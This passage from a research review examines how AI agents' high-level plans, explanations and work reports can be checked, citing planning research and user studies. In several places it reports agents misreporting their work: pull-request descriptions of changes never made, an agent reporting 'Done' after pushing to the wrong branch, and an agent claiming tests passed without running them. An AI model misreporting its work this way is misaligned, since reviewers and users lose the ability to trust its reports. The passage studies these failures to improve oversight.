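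Adding checkers that share the same misreading would hardly help. A second one would still accept all ten misread decompositions and would reduce the share of bad decompositions only from 14.3% to 13.8%. If the two checkers made independent errors and each caught 80% of all bad decompositions, the share would be about 1.2%.

As with refinement failures, small differences in the error rate per step add up over a plan. If each accepted decomposition has a 5.3% chance of being bad and errors are independent, a six-step plan has a 28% chance of containing at least one bad decomposition. At 14.3% per step, the chance is 60%.

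A checker is also less useful if it rejects correct work. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP's published rates imply that its tests rejected about 61% of wrong results but also about 53% of correct ones. Of the results that passed, about 55% were wrong, compared with 59% of all results. These are final results, after VeriMAP had retried much of the work that failed its tests, so the tests were probably more informative on first attempts. But for a user looking at a finished result, a pass was only slight evidence that it was correct.

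## When can a high-level step stand in for its details in an explanation?

An agent's log may contain dozens of actions for one backup. A user who asks why the agent stopped the database service needs only a short answer, such as "the backup requires it, and you asked for a backup". That answer replaces the details with a high-level step, so its reliability depends on whether the assumptions about that step are correct. Planning researchers have developed ways to build such answers from a plan.

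### Reasons built from the structure of a plan

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, treat an explanation as a proof that a step is necessary. They use hybrid planning, with its causal links and declared effects. A step counts as necessary if any of these is true:

- It achieves one of the goals.
- It supplies a fact that another necessary step needs.
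- It was in the initial plan.
- It belongs to the decomposition of another necessary step.

In their example, a phone user wants to send someone a photo. The proof that the user has to open the photo album has four links:

1. Opening the album puts the phone in album mode, which the user needs in order to select the picture.
2. Selecting the picture makes it available to the "send by e-mail" button.
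3. Pressing that button is part of the high-level step "send the picture".
4. "Send the picture" was in the initial plan.

High-level steps inherit causal links from their sub-steps, which makes a shorter explanation possible. For example, "display the picture" consists of opening the album and selecting the photo, and it supplies the selected photo that "send the picture" needs. The shorter explanation leaves out the choice of recipient because one sub-step of "send the picture" supplies it to another. Seegebarth and colleagues also let several detailed facts stand for one abstract fact. "Picture transferred" is true if the picture is attached to an e-mail and the e-mail is sent, or if the picture is printed and faxed. The explanation is then that the user displays the picture in order to send it, and sends it in order to transfer it.

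Suppose the method for "send the picture" attaches the photo to an e-mail but leaves the e-mail in the drafts folder. The stated effect, "picture transferred", is then false, and "send the picture" no longer achieves the goal. Every explanation that relies on that effect also fails, including the explanation that "display the picture" helps get the photo to its recipient.

The four-link proof still works, however, because it ends with "send the picture" being in the initial plan and doesn't depend on what that step achieves. By the same reasoning, listing last week's backups is "necessary" if someone has stored it as a method for "back up the database". A reason based on decomposition shows only where an action came from. To give the user grounds to think the action was useful, the explanation needs a reason based on a causal link, which shows what the action is for.

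Seegebarth and colleagues avoid the false effect in a finished plan because they derive high-level causal links from those between primitive actions, and no action in the faulty method sends the e-mail. An unfinished plan doesn't have all of those actions yet. *User-Centered Planning* describes how declared effects can justify high-level tasks to a user even at this stage, but the justification then depends on the declarations being correct. The kind of hybrid planner Bercher and colleagues describe would detect the mistake when it decomposed the task, because no sub-step could take over the causal link. Most language-model agents have no equivalent check.

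Causal explanations also tend to leave out side effects, because causal links record only the facts that some step or goal needs. The one exception is when a side effect explains the order of the steps. For example, if the planner runs the nightly report before a backup by method B, the explanation for that order can include the fact that the backup would stop the service the report needs. But the user learns this only by asking about the order.

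Correct explanations are easy to find. For a phone-assistance plan with 47 primitive and high-level steps, a prototype found between 1 and 8,147 explanations per step, averaging 961, in about two seconds or less. Choosing one that suits the user is harder, and Seegebarth and colleagues left user studies of that choice to future work. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* builds on their method and translates the proofs into English or German.

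### Do stated effects help people understand a hierarchy?

In 2021, Olz, Wierzba and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*. They showed 200 people with programming skills a planning model of a robot arm that draws letters by moving between nine positions. All the participants saw how the high-level tasks decomposed, and half also saw preconditions and effects inferred from the possible refinements. Everyone then had to work out which positions the arm would have visited after drawing an L or a U.

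The group that saw the inferred effects made a median of six mistakes, compared with eight in the other group (p = 0.03 on a one-sided test). None of the three questions showed a significant difference by itself, and both groups found the task about equally difficult.

This result only weakly supports displaying effects. The participants who saw them could read the answers off the diagram, yet still made a median of six mistakes. About two thirds of all participants reported trouble understanding or completing the task, so a better tutorial might have produced a clearer result. The experiment tested whether people understood a planning model in which every displayed effect was correct, not whether they could judge an agent's plan or notice a false effect.

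### Comparing descriptions with the actual changes

A summary written after the work, unlike a plan, can be compared with a record of what the agent did. Coding agents provide many examples because they often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a written description.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored how well each description matched its code:

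score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope score measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type score is low if, for example, the description mentions tests but no test file changed. The last part measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) whose descriptions scored below 0.61 counted as highly inconsistent.

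| Agent | Pull requests | Highly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% |

Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partly or clearly mismatched descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4% described changes that the agent had not made, 22.0% understated the scope of the changes, and 18.8% were incomplete or contained placeholder text. Describing a change that was never made resembles a high-level step whose stated result never happens, and understating the scope resembles leaving out one of a step's effects. The proportions varied by agent, with descriptions of unmade changes making up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches and understated scope making up 52.8% of Cursor's.

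Some of the false descriptions were probably plans that the agent never replaced with a report of what it had done. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains changes and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot strongly affects this comparison because it produced 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and projects accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are about 62% and 82%. The difference remained significant after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change, but it doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

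The 1.7% figure is probably too low. In a sample of 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score flagged only 54.8% of the clearly mismatched descriptions, and 74.2% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches. If the same rates applied to the whole collection, the true share would be about 2.4%.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions scored an average of 0.94 against their code on one measure of similarity in meaning, and people's descriptions scored 0.93. These scores are less reassuring than they seem, because a description can be similar to the code and still make a false claim. For example, "Stops the service, copies the data and restarts the service" closely resembles a script that does everything except the restart. When Gong and colleagues used a similarity model to detect mismatched descriptions, only 8.3% of those it flagged in the hand-labelled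 sample were clearly mismatched.

Checking individual claims finds far more problems, which helps explain why Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate in work reports. They compared each claim with the record of the session, including test results and deployments. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The code and tests were real, but the agent had pushed to a different branch from the one the pull request used, so the pull request did not contain the requested change and the claim that the work was done was wrong.

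Software can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the actions and results before it. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims they had identified by hand, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model found 60% when simply asked to look for them. The detector may make some of the same errors as the human annotators, so its real accuracy could be lower.

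Even with a log of actions, a reader cannot always tell whether a claim is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 32.0% of the claims in agents' reports concerned outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them. The log shows that the claim was unsupported, but not whether the tests would have passed.

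### What the upper level should disclose

The planning research and the failures described above suggest four things a user needs to know about a high-level step, but no user study has tested them together. The table applies them to the step "back up the database".

| Disclosure | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effects the user can count on | A new copy will exist, whichever method the agent uses | A copy from today exists, and the agent has restored it on a spare server |
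| Effects that remain uncertain | The copy may go to another site | The upload started, but nobody has checked that it finished |
| Side effects that matter later | The backup may stop the service, which the nightly report needs | The service is down, so the report cannot run yet |
| Changes to the plan | None yet | The export hung, so the agent copied the data folder instead |

The entries in the last column are alternatives, since no single backup would produce all of them.

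Confirmed effects matter most when a later step or the user's goal depends on them, because a causal explanation fails if one of those effects is false. The explanation should also state how the agent confirmed the effect. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a plugin passed a start-up test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. They suggest reporting that the simulated test passed and that start-up in the real application "remains to be checked". They have not tested how such wording affects readers.

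Before the work, an effect may be uncertain because the agent has not chosen a method. Afterwards, the copy either is or isn't at the other site, and any uncertainty remains only because no one has checked. Anyone who still reports that the copy "may" be off site should therefore explain what the agent failed to check.

**Side effects** need to be filtered because a plan can have too many to list. If each step had as many possible effects as the average step in the drink-mixing domain, a six-step plan would have around 168. A planner could list only those that would make a later step's precondition false. For the backup, that list would include the stopped service but omit the off-site copy, so the planner also has to list effects that would violate the user's own restrictions, such as keeping data on the premises.

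If a displayed plan isn't revised, it can describe work that the agent abandoned, even if the agent had a good reason to change course. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which planned steps have a matching action and which actions were never planned. An interface could do this from the log, without relying on the agent to report that it had changed its plan.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces *AgentMonBench*, which tests whether automated monitors can find, with evidence, important choices that an agent did not bring to the user's attention, such as assumptions and departures from instructions. It does not test whether users make better decisions with the monitors' help.

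### The cost of longer explanations

More detail takes longer to read and may make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 participants each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface shows the plan's steps with detailed actions under each, and users can collapse the actions into a summary.

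In the first study, participants found the full record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large consequences. For example, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added all three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. Three participants also wanted to see more clearly what had changed when the agent revised its plan. Their requests give some direct support for disclosing revisions, but they don't show that disclosure would help.

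The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the main actions, a written answer with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments overall | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Answer with evidence | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
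| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Participants did worst with the flowchart, which most resembles a list of high-level steps, when the agent was wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. Showing requirements and assumptions seemed to help, but it took about a third longer. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

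Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then added requirements and assumptions to the full record and compared the result with the original display. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new version and 73% with the original, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Correctly rejecting an answer took them 230 seconds on average with the new version and 271 with the original. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new version and 3.6 with the original.

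The green ticks marking requirements as complete may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement received a tick even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. The study therefore shows a danger of displaying unverified claims as confirmed effects, but not how people would respond to ticks that came from a separate check.

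Several participants wanted a short default view with details on request, which would reduce reading time. One suggested highlighting the unverified requirements and listing the most important assumptions first. For the backup, the user would then first see that the service is down, or that nobody has tested the copy, and could click to see the confirmed effects. Whether this would prevent false confidence is untested.

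### What studies of hierarchical agent plans have tested

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people plans with up to three levels of steps, numbered 1, 1.1 and 1.1.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2026 standards, generated the plans, which covered six everyday tasks such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

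Neither kind of involvement made people better at judging when to trust the agent. Editing helped when the plan had an obvious structural fault but often damaged plans that were already good. Involvement also increased the mental effort participants reported.

In the study by He et al., people who could not edit the plans trusted the three flawed ones almost as often as the three sound ones (79–97% versus 81–97%, depending on the task and group). A hierarchy of plausible steps therefore gave them little help in telling the two apart. The study did not vary what the plans disclosed about each step, so it cannot show whether a list of effects would have helped.

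One flawed plan failed because a high-level step did not match what the agent did under it. The user wanted two currency exchanges, and the plan put both under a single top-level step. The agent turned each top-level step into exactly one action, so it made only one of the exchanges. None of the participants who had to use the plan as written got the right result, although at least 80% of them had trusted it.
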